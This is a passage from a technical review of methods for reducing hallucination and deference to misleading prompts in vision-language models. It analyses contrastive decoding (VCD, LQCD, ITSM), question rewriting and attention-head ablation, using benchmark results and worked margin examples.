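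The cue may not add the same amount to both margins. If it adds c with the clear image and c′ with the noisy one, its remaining effect is (1 + a)c − ac′. The model may rely more on the text when the image is noisy, which would make c′ larger than c and let the subtraction cancel part of the cue's effect. With a = 1, c = 3 and c′ = 4.5, the remaining effect is 1.5 and VCD answers "no" again. With c′ = 6, the effect is zero. But if c′ were smaller than c, VCD would amplify the cue's effect.

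Pi and colleagues found that most of their models changed their answers more often at lower resolution, which seems to favour a larger c′. This isn't conclusive, because a poor image also brings the neutral margin closer to zero, where even a cue of the same strength overturns more answers. Comparing c with c′ would take only four runs per question, with the clear and noisy images each tested with and without the cue.

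The example also depends on the noisy copy making the model more likely to report the absent cat. VCD's design relies on this effect, but measurements on neutral questions mostly show the opposite.

### Do the gains on neutral questions reflect better vision?

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) tested VCD on POPE and found that it mainly changed "no" answers to "yes". The table shows their results, in per cent, for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, first without VCD and then with it. GQA is one of the image collections in the extended version of POPE. Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are in the image, so the last two columns can be calculated from the others. The percentage of present objects confirmed is accuracy plus the share of "yes" answers minus 50, and the percentage of absent objects denied is accuracy minus that share plus 50.

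| Questions | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | 87.1 → 88.6 | 39.2 → 46.4 | 76.3 → 85.0 | 97.9 → 92.2 |
| MSCOCO, adversarial | 83.6 → 81.9 | 42.6 → 53.1 | 76.2 → 85.0 | 91.0 → 78.8 |
| GQA, adversarial | 80.9 → 78.0 | 54.0 → 63.3 | 84.9 → 91.3 | 76.9 → 64.7 |

With VCD, the model confirmed more present objects in every row, but it also accepted more absent ones. Accuracy rose only on the random MSCOCO questions, where the model without VCD had answered "no" too often and rarely accepted an absent object.

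VCD shifts answers towards "yes" because it subtracts the noisy image's scores, which lean towards "no". With the noisy copy alone, the model said "yes" to only 28.2 per cent of the random MSCOCO questions. It had stopped detecting real objects rather than started imagining likely ones. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of fruit. The model wrongly counted four uncut fruits in the clear image, then three, two and none as the noise increased, and with VCD it still answered four.

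*BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) found a larger shift on 9,000 POPE questions, using a model compressed to 4-bit precision. VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from 42.1 to 57.8 per cent and lowered accuracy from 85.9 to 83.2 per cent. When given only an image corrupted with very heavy noise, the model answered "yes" to just 0.3 per cent of the questions.

Yin and colleagues tried two sham mitigations to show that such gains need have little to do with vision. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the question, and the other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. On the random MSCOCO questions, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 86.7 per cent without any method, 89.2 with VCD, 90.2 with the added sentence and 90.0 with the close answers changed. The added sentence would pass as a good mitigation on this test, even though it pushes the model towards the wrong answer on half of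 the questions. This is a problem for anyone using neutral POPE scores to predict resistance to misleading wording.

#### Sampling and the plausibility cut-off

Some of the reported gains come instead from the cut-off, which removes any answer less than a tenth as probable as the top one. For one question about an absent mobile phone, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave "no" a probability of 91.2 per cent and "yes" 8.8 per cent. Sampling would choose the wrong answer about once in eleven tries. The cut-off removes "yes", so the model always answers correctly, as it would with greedy decoding.

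On the random MSCOCO questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 83.6 per cent with plain sampling, 85.4 with sampling and the cut-off, and 87.8 with sampling and full VCD. Greedy decoding alone scored 87.1. Yin and colleagues say the cut-off accounts for nearly all of the improvement from contrastive decoding. It did on the adversarial GQA questions, where it accounted for 1.2 of the 1.3 points, but on the random MSCOCO questions it accounted for only 1.8 of 4.2. Most of the remaining gain presumably came from the shift towards "yes".

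Bendre and colleagues found the same pattern in image descriptions. With plain sampling, 57.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions mentioned at least one absent object. The rate was 57.2 per cent with VCD, 53.4 with only the cut-off and 50.0 with greedy decoding. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, VCD reduced the rate from 31.2 to 28.8 per cent, but greedy decoding reduced it to 22.8.

#### Does the subtraction distinguish true from false?

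A shift towards "yes" would be less of a problem if it were smaller for absent objects than for present ones. Bendre and colleagues checked this by measuring g − g′ for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 MSCOCO questions from POPE. When the model answered "yes", g − g′ averaged +3.32 if the object was absent and +3.60 if it was present. VCD pushed 96.5 per cent of the false "yes" answers further towards "yes".

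They also ranked the "yes" answers by how strongly VCD pushed them towards "no". A useful method would rank false answers above true ones. In random pairs of one false and one true answer, the false answer ranked higher 52.3 per cent of the time, which is not clearly different from chance. An artificial correction, built from the model's internal information about whether the object was there, reached about 88 per cent on the same test. So the test could have detected a useful correction, and the model contained the information needed for one.

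Adding a constant 0.84 to every question's yes-minus-no margin, whatever the image, raised accuracy from 85.5 to 86.9 per cent, while VCD lowered it to 85.0. Bendre and colleagues chose the constant that worked best on these same questions, which favours it slightly. However, adding VCD's average shift to every margin also beat VCD, at 86.5 per cent.

Bendre and colleagues also analysed the layers of one model only. A simple classifier reading the model's internal state could tell whether the object was present from the eighth of its 32 layers. The difference between the clear and noisy runs was largest at the nineteenth layer, and later layers removed about four fifths of it. As they acknowledge, a late difference could still be based on good information, so the depth alone proves little.

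#### The case for contrastive methods

Yin and colleagues' conclusion that the gains are entirely unrelated to reducing hallucination is too strong. For a model that misses many real objects, a shift towards "yes" is useful even if it doesn't come from better vision. Anyone who uses sampling also benefits from a gain over it, although greedy decoding may achieve most of that gain with less than half the computation. The evidence against VCD does not apply equally to every method that contrasts a good input with a worse one.

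In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided the yes-or-no problem by asking models to choose which of five named objects was in an image. They used 2,000 MSCOCO images and measured whether the subtraction raised the logit of the real object relative to those of the absent ones. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD did so for only 41.6 per cent of the questions, and accuracy fell from 71.1 to 69.2 per cent. When they raised a from 1 to 3, accuracy fell to 63.3 per cent.

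Two methods that degrade the image inside the model did much better. SID, which keeps only the least informative parts of the image for the second run, favoured the real object on 74.7 per cent of the questions and raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent. AvisC, which selects parts of the image by attention, favoured it on 98.3 per cent and raised accuracy to 83.1 per cent. On POPE, AvisC also raised the share of present objects confirmed from 74.4 to 76.0 per cent and lowered the share of absent objects accepted from 8.1 to 7.0 per cent.

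Chen and colleagues scored sampled answers on the five-option questions, so some of these gains may come from more decisive choices. Still, their results make it hard to dismiss all contrastive decoding methods. They are also compatible with Bendre and colleagues' finding that SID moved false "yes" answers 1.61 towards "yes" and true "yes" answers 3.11. Both shifts favour "yes" on a yes-or-no question, but a choice between a real object and an absent one depends only on the difference between the shifts, which favours the real object.

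However, if a leading cue adds equally to both runs, it keeps its full weight with SID and AvisC, as it does with VCD, despite the better targeting. These two methods would resist the cue better than VCD only by giving more weight to the right visual evidence.

#### Fewer errors or fewer details

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six decoding and activation methods on three open models and found that lower hallucination usually came with less informative descriptions. CEI, which adds a signal to the model's hidden states, cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 46.6 to 31.0 per cent, but it also cut the share of real objects mentioned from 79.6 to 68.6 per cent.

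VCD, by contrast, raised the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with hallucinations on AMBER from 31.3 to 44.0 per cent, and the share of real objects mentioned from 48.7 to 51.0 per cent. In some results, hallucinations fell without a drop in the share of real objects mentioned. CAAC, which adjusts attention, lowered the share of LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions with hallucinations from 33.0 to 30.0 per cent and left the share of real objects mentioned about the same.

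These results provide little direct evidence about leading cues, but they matter for false presuppositions. A model that describes less will not necessarily point out the mistake when asked the colour of a cat that isn't in the image. VCD tends to mention more objects, both real and hallucinated, which gives no reason to expect it to make such corrections more common.

### Which false cues a shift towards "yes" would help with

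If VCD mainly shifts answers towards "yes", its effect on a leading question should depend on the direction of the cue. Suppose the model detects a ball in the park photograph (g = 1), but the user says there isn't one (c = −1.5). The margin falls to −0.5 and the model wrongly answers "no". A shift of 1.2, close to the average that Bendre and colleagues measured over all questions, raises the margin to 0.7 and corrects the answer.

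The same shift causes an error when the cat is absent. With g = −1 and a weak cue of 0.5 suggesting a cat, the margin is −0.5 and the model still correctly answers "no". The shift raises the margin to 0.7, which changes the answer to "yes". VCD should therefore help when a user falsely denies that an object is present and hurt when a user falsely claims that one is.

The prediction is firmer for false denials because the shift varies between questions. Bendre and colleagues report an average of +1.23 over all 9,000 questions and about +3.6 over the 3,710 that the model answered "yes". The average over the other 5,290 must therefore have been about −0.4, slightly towards "no". VCD pushes the answer strongly in the right direction when the model sees the object, but it may do no harm, and could even help, when the object is absent and the model firmly denies it.

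VCD probably does its harm on absent objects that the model only weakly denies. In the same experiment, it raised the share of absent objects that the model accepted from 5.7 to 13.2 per cent (calculated from the reported accuracy and share of "yes" answers), even though the questions were neutral. A false assertion in the question would leave more absent objects only weakly denied, so a small shift could change the model's answer.

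The effect would also depend on how a model responds to opinions in general. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, Qwen-VL said "no" to nearly every leading question, so a push towards "yes" could raise its accuracy considerably. mPLUG-Owl2.1 said "yes" to nearly everything and would probably get worse. Neither result would show that VCD had made the model less deferential. In an overall score, a loss on false assertions could also cancel out a gain on false denials, so a test needs to cover both directions and score them separately.

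Making answers more decisive can remove random errors on neutral questions, but this gain should not carry over when the cue makes the wrong answer more likely than the correct one, and errors can then become more consistent. In the worked example, plain sampling answers the neutral question about the cat correctly 73 per cent of the time, and greedy decoding always does. The cue of 1.5 lowers the probability of the correct answer to 38 per cent, so sampling is still right 38 per cent of the time, while greedy decoding is always wrong.

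*Flattery in Motion* (2025) provides some evidence for this from questions about video. Taking the majority answer from three sampled runs should remove random errors, but it only lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score for susceptibility to misleading input from 44.9 to 44.7.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

We have found no test of VCD or OPERA on neutral and leading versions of the same questions, though one may exist. Zhao and colleagues mention contrasting a clear image with a distorted one only to distinguish it from their own method, which contrasts two wordings.

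*Treble Counterfactual VLMs* (2025) reports the closest available result. It used VCD and OPERA as baselines on MMHal-Bench, the same 96 open-ended questions that Lee and colleagues used to test Volcano. One of the benchmark's eight categories, called adversarial, asks about objects that are not in the image, so it serves as a small test of false presuppositions. The scores below are for LLaVA-1.5, and higher is better. The last column averages the other seven categories.

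| Decoding | Adversarial category | Other seven categories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| VCD | 2.18 | 2.76 |
| OPERA | 2.25 | 2.69 |

Both methods improved the adversarial score, by 0.35 and 0.42 points, but they improved the other categories more, by 0.67 and 0.60. Part of the gain seems to have carried over to questions with false presuppositions, but the category has only about 12 questions. A gain of 0.35 is therefore about four points in total, which could come from better replies to one or two questions. The questions also have no neutral counterparts, so the result can't show how much the false presuppositions had lowered accuracy before either method was applied.

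*Antidote* (2025) introduced CP-Bench, a larger set of suitable test questions with 500 false presuppositions and 500 true ones. The false presuppositions name objects that often occur in similar scenes, such as a railway in a picture related to trains. VCD's subtraction should remove such guesses if it works as intended, and the true presuppositions would show whether the model also rejects correct premises.

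## Decoding that contrasts a neutral wording with a leading one

Visual contrastive decoding degrades the image in one of its two runs but leaves any false cue in the question in both. Zhao and colleagues built a method that keeps the image as it is and compares two wordings of the question, one with the cue and one without. They called it Leading Query Contrastive Decoding (LQCD) in 2024, and ITSM in the revised paper, which adds several adjustments. With this method, models often scored higher on leading questions than they had on neutral ones without it. Removing a cue should at best bring a model back to its neutral accuracy, so the gain beyond that needs another explanation.

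### Two wordings of one question

The method starts by having a language model rewrite the user's question so that it no longer suggests an answer. The rewriting prompt contains three worked examples. In one, the question whether the sky is sunny loses the added remark that it doesn't seem to be. The multimodal model then processes the image twice, once with the rewritten question and once with the original leading one, and LQCD combines the two sets of scores:

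$$\text{score}(w) = (1+a)\,z^{N}_w - a\,z^{L}_w$$

Here z^N is the logit of word w under the neutral wording and z^L is its logit under the leading one. The formula is the same as in visual contrastive decoding, with the leading question in place of the noisy image. In the paper's example, a traffic light is green and the user is "pretty sure it's red". The user's claim raises the logit of "red" in the leading run, so the subtraction lowers it in the result.

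LQCD also uses the plausibility cut-off. Zhao and colleagues set both the subtraction strength a and the cut-off's threshold β to 0.1 throughout. Visual contrastive decoding usually uses a strength ten times as high, so the subtraction in LQCD is weak.

In ITSM, a is no longer fixed but grows with the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, so the subtraction is stronger when a cue changes the answer a lot. The revised paper does not give the values of the settings that control this. ITSM keeps a filter for implausible words and adds a scaler based on the sentiment of the question. The scaler applies the same factor to every word, so the factor cancels when the probabilities are normalised and can't favour one answer over another.

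### Results compared with neutral accuracy

Zhao and colleagues also ran an "oracle" version of LQCD, which uses the benchmark's original neutral question instead of a rewritten one. This version shows how the method performs when the rewriting is perfect. The table lists the accuracies reported in the 2024 paper, in per cent.

| Benchmark and model | Neutral question | Leading question | LQCD | LQCD, oracle |
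|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE adversarial: Qwen-VL | 82.2 | 49.0 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| POPE adversarial: CogVLM2 | 86.8 | 57.0 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| POPE adversarial: InternVL-1.5 | 78.8 | 59.0 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| POPE adversarial: LLaVA-NeXT | 84.6 | 70.9 | 84.8 | 85.3 |
| POPE adversarial: mPLUG-Owl2.1 | 80.0 | 51.5 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| RealworldQA: Qwen-VL | 52.1 | 10.7 | 48.4 | 52.6 |
| RealworldQA: CogVLM2 | 63.7 | 9.2 | 30.1 | 66.8 |
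| RealworldQA: InternVL-1.5 | 59.1 | 40.8 | 50.7 | 62.2 |
| RealworldQA: LLaVA-NeXT | 56.9 | 42.2 | 54.5 | 58.0 |
| RealworldQA: mPLUG-Owl2.1 | 55.7 | 32.2 | 38.0 | 56.2 |

On POPE, LQCD reversed nearly all of the drop in score that the cues caused. Across the three settings, it beat the neutral score in 10 of 15 comparisons, and the oracle version did so in 13. Some of these margins are only a few tenths of a point, well within sampling noise. The results on AMBER's attribute and relation questions were similar, with LQCD above the neutral score in 5 of 10 comparisons and never more than 3.4 points below it.

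On RealworldQA, which was harder, CogVLM2 recovered only 38 per cent of its loss with LQCD, although the oracle version took it above its neutral score. The two versions differ only in the neutral question they use, so the rewriting must have caused the shortfall of nearly 37 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute such gaps to complex questions placing greater demands on the rewriting prompt. The three examples in that prompt are all short yes-or-no questions. None has answer options or an instruction like RealworldQA's to reply with a single word or number, and a rewriter could easily drop or alter these parts. That would not explain why LLaVA-NeXT lost so much less than CogVLM2, unless CogVLM2 depends more on the exact instructions.

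ITSM did better on the same question set. It raised CogVLM2 to 47.71, a recovered share of 71 per cent, still 16 points below the neutral score of 63.66. On adversarial POPE, it raised Qwen-VL to 85.6, slightly above LQCD. However, the revised paper marks three ScienceQA scores as higher than the neutral baseline when they are lower, and one of its comparisons lists the old LQCD scores under the name ITSM, which contradicts its main results.

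### How a method can beat the neutral baseline

In the additive model used for visual contrastive decoding, g is the yes-minus-no margin for the neutral question and the cue adds c to it. LQCD has one run without the cue and one with it, so its margin is

$$(1+a)\,g - a\,(g+c) = g - a\,c$$

LQCD more than cancels the cue, pushing the answer in the opposite direction by an amount that depends on a and on the strength of the cue. For the photograph with no cat, g = −1, and a user's suggestion that there is a cat adds c = 1.5. With a = 1, the margin becomes −2.5, so the model favors "no" more strongly than it would have without the suggestion.

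Every cue in this data is false, so the cue reveals the answer to any yes-or-no question, although Zhao and colleagues write that they made sure the cues did not leak the answers. Pushing the model away from the cue therefore pushes it towards the correct answer. Suppose the image were blank and the model had no preference, so that g = 0. The margin would be −a × c, and LQCD would answer correctly whenever the cue moved the model in the intended direction, without using the image.

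With several options, the leak is smaller. A false cue in RealworldQA rules out one answer without revealing which of the others is right.

#### The small weight and the cut-off

The leak may not account for much of the surplus in the 2024 results. With a at only 0.1, a cue of 1.5 moves the neutral margin by 0.15, which reverses only answers that were almost evenly balanced. Most of LQCD's recovery must have come from answering the neutral question.

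The cut-off is a more likely source of the extra points, because the models sampled their answers and the neutral baseline had no cut-off. If a model favours the correct "no" over "yes" by 2.5 logits, for example, plain sampling gives the right answer 92.4 per cent of the time. Adding the weak contrast raises this to 93.4 per cent, while the cut-off removes "yes" and raises it to 100 per cent.

The oracle version beat the neutral scores on adversarial POPE by about 2 points on average. Yin and colleagues gained nearly as much from the cut-off alone, using a different model. If the neutral baseline used greedy decoding, or sampling with the same cut-off, any remaining gain would have to come from the contrast.

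Zhao and colleagues' own test on neutral questions supports the same conclusion. They report that LQCD slightly improves accuracy on these questions. But the rewritten version of a neutral question is identical or almost identical to the original, so the two runs give nearly the same scores and the subtraction leaves the margin at g. The gain can therefore hardly come from removing a cue. The revised paper reports a larger rise, from 63 to 80, on neutral questions from MME, which resistance to misleading wording cannot explain either.

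Neither account fully explains the results for Qwen-VL. Leading questions made it say "no" to nearly every object, whatever the cue suggested, so subtracting the leading scores should have pushed it towards "yes". Instead, it shifted towards "no". By the formulas used for the earlier POPE tables, the model confirmed about 84 per cent of present objects on neutral questions and 77 per cent with LQCD, while its denials of absent objects rose from 80 to 94 per cent. This shift raised accuracy in the adversarial setting, where the model had accepted many absent objects, and lowered it by 2 points in the random setting. A cut-off based on the leading question might produce this pattern by sometimes removing "yes", but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

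#### Evidence from text-only models

*Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Shangguan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to text-only models, with a = 1. One of its tests put a wrong answer before each question from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. One wrong answer was that eating watermelon seeds makes watermelons grow in the stomach. The score below is the percentage of questions on which the model rated the best answer above the other options.

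| Model | Original question | With a wrong answer added | With neutral-leading contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34.6 | 27.8 | 39.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 37.3 | 29.6 | 42.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1 | 40.1 | 57.5 |

All three models scored 4 to 6 points higher than they had on the original questions. This measure compares the scores of fixed answers, so random sampling errors play no part in it. The always-false cue is a much better explanation. A prompt that states a misconception raises that misconception's score, so subtracting the scores from that prompt pushes down a popular wrong answer, which the researchers had in effect marked as the one to avoid.

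Instruction contrastive decoding, one of the methods that Bendre and colleagues analysed, lacks that information. It also keeps the image and contrasts two prompts, but its worse prompt misleadingly describes the model's role instead of making a claim about the object in the question. In Bendre and colleagues' ranking test, it placed a false "yes" answer above a true one in 63.9 per cent of random pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In image descriptions, random noise of about the same size as the method's adjustment worked at least as well. LQCD would probably look far more selective if the ranking test were run on Zhao and colleagues' data, because the direction of each cue there already separates present objects from absent ones.

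### What happens when the user is right

The derivation holds whether the cue is true or false. The next table applies it to a true cue about the absent cat and to the half-hidden ball from the discussion of fine-tuning, which the model misses until a user points it out. Each cell gives the margin and the resulting answer.

| Case | Neutral question | Question with cue | Rewriting only (a = 0) | Contrast (a = 1) |
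|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cat, user says there is one (c = 1.5) | −1.0, "no" | 0.5, "yes" | −1.0, "no" | −2.5, "no" |
| No cat, user says there isn't one (c = −1.5) | −1.0, "no" | −2.5, "no" | −1.0, "no" | 0.5, "yes" |
| Ball present but missed, user says there is one (c = 1.5) | −0.6, "no" | 0.9, "yes" | −0.6, "no" | −2.1, "no" |

When the user correctly says that there is no cat, the model would answer "no" with or without the user's opinion, but the contrast pushes it away from that opinion to a wrong "yes". For the ball, rewriting alone discards a useful correction, and the contrast reinforces the original mistake.

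With a = 0.1, as in the 2024 experiments, the true cue about the cat would leave the margin at −0.85 and the answer would stay correct. In this example, the answer would flip only if a exceeded two thirds. A weight small enough to be safe also removes most of the contrast's effect, so it adds little to plain rewriting.

ITSM's adaptive weight, a, gives partial protection. The true cue about the cat agrees with the answer the model already favours, so it raises the probability of "no" only from 73 to 92 per cent, while the false cue lowers it from 73 to 38. Because the true cue changes the probabilities less, a should be smaller for it. But the true cue about the ball lowers the probability of "no" from 65 to 29 per cent, about as much as the false cue does. The weight depends on whether a cue agrees with the model, not on whether the cue is correct, and a correction is useful only when the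 model is wrong.

The effect of the cut-off depends on which question supplies the probabilities, which the formula in the 2024 paper does not specify. If the neutral question supplies them, "yes" is more than a third as probable as "no" in the cat example, so the cut-off keeps "yes" and the answer still flips. If the leading question supplies them, the true cue makes "yes" less than a tenth as probable as "no", so the cut-off removes "yes" and preserves the correct answer. However, using the leading question would also remove the correct answer whenever a false cue was strong enough, and it would not help in the ball example, where the cut-off keeps both answers.

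The revised paper tests cues that agree with the correct answer, but its text gives no scores for them, so readers can't compare the loss from true cues with the gain from false ones. The correction rate that Pi and colleagues measured would be useful here. If rewriting works perfectly, this rate should fall to about zero, apart from chance changes, because the model never receives the correction in a usable form.

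Work on text-only models suggests that the problem is not limited to this method. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that removing a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy in open models reduced it considerably and left most other abilities intact, but also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. In another experiment, when the user and an apparently reliable source disagreed, models sided with the source more often. If a rewriter deletes every added claim, the model can't weigh those claims by how reliable their source seems.

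### Rewriting without the contrast

When a is set to zero, a language model simply rewrites the question and the multimodal model answers the new version. If the rewriting succeeds, no false cue reaches the multimodal model. A mitigation tuned on neutral questions could then work on the kind of input it was designed for, and it should keep all the gain it shows on neutral questions. The multimodal model would be no more resistant to misleading wording than before, but this may not matter to a user who receives the right answer.

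In the earlier comparison, chain of thought, the detailed prompt and Volcano all answered questions that still contained the cue, while LQCD based its answers on questions from which a language model had already removed it. Much of LQCD's lead may therefore reflect the rewriting. A fairer comparison would give every method the rewritten question, but Zhao and colleagues do not report one.

In the 2024 paper, adding the contrast and the cut-off to rewriting raised accuracy and F1 on POPE and made the results more consistent across models. In the revised paper, F1 in the adversarial setting was 84.3 with the full method and 77.4 with rewriting alone. That difference is substantial, but it combines the effects of the contrast and the cut-off. The lower figure is also puzzling, because all five models had a neutral F1 of at least 79.5 in this setting, so answering the rewritten questions gave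 a worse result than answering the originals would have. Faulty rewriting is an obvious possible explanation, although on adversarial POPE the rewritten and original questions led to almost the same LQCD scores for every model except InternVL-1.5.

Shangguan and colleagues separated the two parts on a different task. They asked text-only models to classify 2,000 Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative, by sentiment. In one version, the question ended with a confident wrong opinion. In the other, they asked whether we can conclude that the sentiment is positive "given that the text mentions" three invented details. The second version resembles a false presupposition because the false material is part of the question.

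| Llama-2-7B on Yelp reviews | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original question | 97.25 |
| Wrong opinion added | 62.00 |
| Wrong opinion added, rewriting and contrast | 97.30 |
| Invented details in the question | 57.10 |
| Invented details, rewriting only | 75.55 |
| Invented details, rewriting and contrast | 76.65 |

With an added opinion, the full method restored all of the lost accuracy. With invented details, it restored less than half, and rewriting accounted for 18.45 of the 19.55 points gained. The contrast added only the remaining 1.1 points, which could be due to chance, even though a = 1 and the claims always supported a wrong answer.

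Incomplete rewriting could explain both the weak recovery and the small contribution from the contrast. If some invented details remain in the supposedly neutral question, they affect both runs, and the subtraction can't remove what the runs have in common. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Without the method, a single invented detail lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy to 75.15 per cent, and the model scored about the same with three details when the full method was applied.

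The method helped larger models less. On IMDB film reviews, one invented detail lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy from 94.85 to 87.30 per cent, and the full method lowered it further, to 85.60.

On the Yelp questions with invented details, Llama-2-7B scored 57.10 per cent with no mitigation. Chain of thought lowered that to 55.20, and a prompt from Qian and colleagues that tells the model to think twice lowered it to 48.30. Removing false material from the question, even imperfectly, worked much better than asking the model to reason around it.

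Rewriting a user's statement as a neutral question can also help by changing its grammatical form. *SWAY* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which text-only models were considerably more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, especially when the statements were in the first person. Turning "I think there's a cat" into "Is there a cat?" would change the form as well as remove the opinion.

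### Why a false presupposition is harder to rewrite

An added opinion is usually a separate sentence or clause. To make "Is there a cat in the image? It looks like there is one" neutral, the rewriter only has to delete the second sentence. It can do this without access to the image, whether or not the opinion is true.

The question "What colour is the cat?" presupposes a cat but contains no stated opinion to delete, so a rewriter that looks for opinions may leave it unchanged. The two runs would then be identical, and contrasting them would have no effect. Replacing the question with "Is there a cat in the image?" removes the presupposition but changes what is being asked, so a user whose photograph does contain a cat would be told "yes" instead of its colour.

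Some presuppositions have a more convenient neutral form. "Why are there five ducks in the image?" can become "How many ducks are there in the image?", and the answer "six" shows that the premise is wrong. GPT-4 made the opposite change when it created the leading version of MM-Vet, so the original questions could have been used for an oracle test. Zhao and colleagues report no results on these questions for LQCD or ITSM.

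The contrast is also unsuitable when the two wordings call for different kinds of answer. A reply might start with "no" when the question is whether there is a cat, and with "orange" when the question is what colour the cat is. Subtracting the second question's scores from the first's lowers the score of every likely colour, including the correct one. Even if there is a cat, the model is then left to choose between "yes" and "no", which doesn't answer the question about its colour.

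A two-stage procedure would avoid this. The model would first answer "Is there a cat in the image?" and would answer the question about the cat's colour only after a "yes". The results of Khayatan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the possible gain. If the first answer always decided whether the model continued, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rejection rate for false premises would rise from 6.3 to 54.6 per cent, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 64.8 to 81.5 per cent. With this procedure, any mitigation that improved answers to neutral questions about existence would also improve the rejection of false premises.

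The first stage would also block some questions whose premises are true. With neutral wording on adversarial POPE, Qwen-VL answered "no" for about 16 per cent of the objects that were present, and a user who asked for the colour of one of those objects would be told that it wasn't there. The rewriter would also need a way to select which presuppositions to check. "What colour is the collar on the dog's neck?" assumes a dog and a collar, and a text-only rewriter cannot determine which of them, if either, is missing. Each assumption checked adds another model run and another chance of a mistaken objection.

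## Inside the model: heads that copy the prompt, and false premises noticed but not rejected

Rewriting a question can remove a false claim before a multimodal model sees it, but doesn't explain why the model would have accepted the claim. If ordinary hallucination and deference to the prompt have the same cause, correcting one should also reduce the other. Researchers have looked for causes by switching off parts of a model and by examining its internal activations before it answers.

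### Describing objects that are not there

The counting experiment in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* used three models with about 7 billion parameters each: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro. Each model first answered a neutral question about how many objects an image contained. If it answered correctly, it then received a prompt to describe one to five more objects than the image contained.

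With two to four objects in the image, the models usually gave the true number, but they accepted the false number in the prompt in roughly 20 to 40 per cent of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. Above four objects, they accepted it in up to 80 or 90 per cent of cases, and the size of the overstatement hardly mattered. Models described fifty-nine cats in an image of nine. They also invented details to fit the false number, as when Qwen2-VL was shown two pairs of leggings and described a third pair as white and without a pattern.

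The models had counted the objects correctly in all these images, but when there were five or more, they gave the true number a lower probability on the neutral question and neighbouring numbers a higher one. Across individual images, probability on the neutral question correlated with compliance at 0.46 for Janus-Pro, 0.37 for Qwen2-VL and 0.1 for LLaVA-OneVision. The paper doesn't specify which number's probability this is, but the positive correlations fit its conclusion only if it is the false number's. Squaring the correlations suggests that this probability explains roughly 21, 14 and 1 per cent of the variation in compliance, respectively.

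Accuracy on neutral questions would have been a poor guide to how often the models accepted false premises. Qwen2-VL counted correctly in 86.0 per cent of images with three objects and the same share of images with six. Janus-Pro's accuracy was 87.7 per cent for both. Yet both models accepted false numbers far more often when an image had more than four objects.

### Switching off attention heads

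An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how relevant the earlier tokens are and passes on a weighted mix of their information. These models have hundreds of heads. To find those that copy false numbers from the prompt, the researchers switched heads off one at a time by mean ablation. If H_t is a head's output at token t and there are T tokens, mean ablation replaces every output with the average:

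$$\tilde{H}_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} H_s$$

The head still adds a signal, but the signal is the same at every token, so it can no longer convey that a particular token was "4".

The researchers ranked the heads by how often switching one off changed a false number to the true one. Switching off the top-ranked head alone did this in 31 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the model. They also tried switching off the top three, five and ten heads together, and settled on three for Qwen2-VL and ten for each of the other two models. Switching off ten heads in Qwen2-VL instead of three cut its success rate from 67 per cent to 3 per cent.

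The table shows results in per cent before and after switching off the chosen heads. As a control, the researchers switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Measure | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| False number accepted | 42.58 → 1.42 | 56.51 → 3.22 | 64.10 → 10.19 |
| False number accepted, random heads off | 42.58 → 37.80 | 56.51 → 54.60 | 64.10 → 58.30 |
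| True number given despite the false one | 45.68 → 77.80 | 37.70 → 70.66 | 30.54 → 70.90 |
| Neutral counting question, all images | 76.89 → 81.24 | 78.49 → 79.29 | 80.32 → 79.41 |
| POPE | 89.3 → 89.3 | 85.0 → 86.0 | 86.3 → 87.3 |
| False colour accepted | 99.04 → 4.79 | 79.73 → 20.28 | 85.22 → 44.58 |

Changing random heads made little difference, so the effect comes from the particular heads chosen. But the models did not always give the correct answer when they rejected the false number. After the change, 19 to 26 per cent of replies gave a different wrong number or no number, up from 5 to 12 per cent. The recovered share was 53 to 59 per cent, in a test that used only images the models had counted correctly under neutral wording.

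The researchers seem to have chosen and tested the heads on the same counting prompts, which would favour the method. The colour test is a useful check because it used the heads chosen for counting on different prompts, such as a request to describe the purple banana when the banana was yellow. LLaVA-OneVision gave the correct colour in 1 per cent of cases before the heads were removed and 79 per cent after. Qwen2-VL went from 20 to 70 per cent and Janus-Pro from 15 to 45. The paper reports the random-head control only for counting, so part of the smaller improvement in Janus-Pro could be a general effect of removing ten heads.

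LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL are built on the same language model, Qwen2, but have different vision encoders. The same two first-layer heads are the most influential in both models, and five of their top ten heads are the same. This suggests the copying comes mainly from the language model rather than from the parts that process the image.

### One cause or two?

If these heads also caused ordinary object hallucination, switching them off should have raised POPE scores. All three models had room to improve, but none gained more than a point. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning on LRV-Instruction improved answers to neutral questions without reducing deference. These roughly opposite results are consistent with the two problems having separate causes, although the experiments used different models and different kinds of question.

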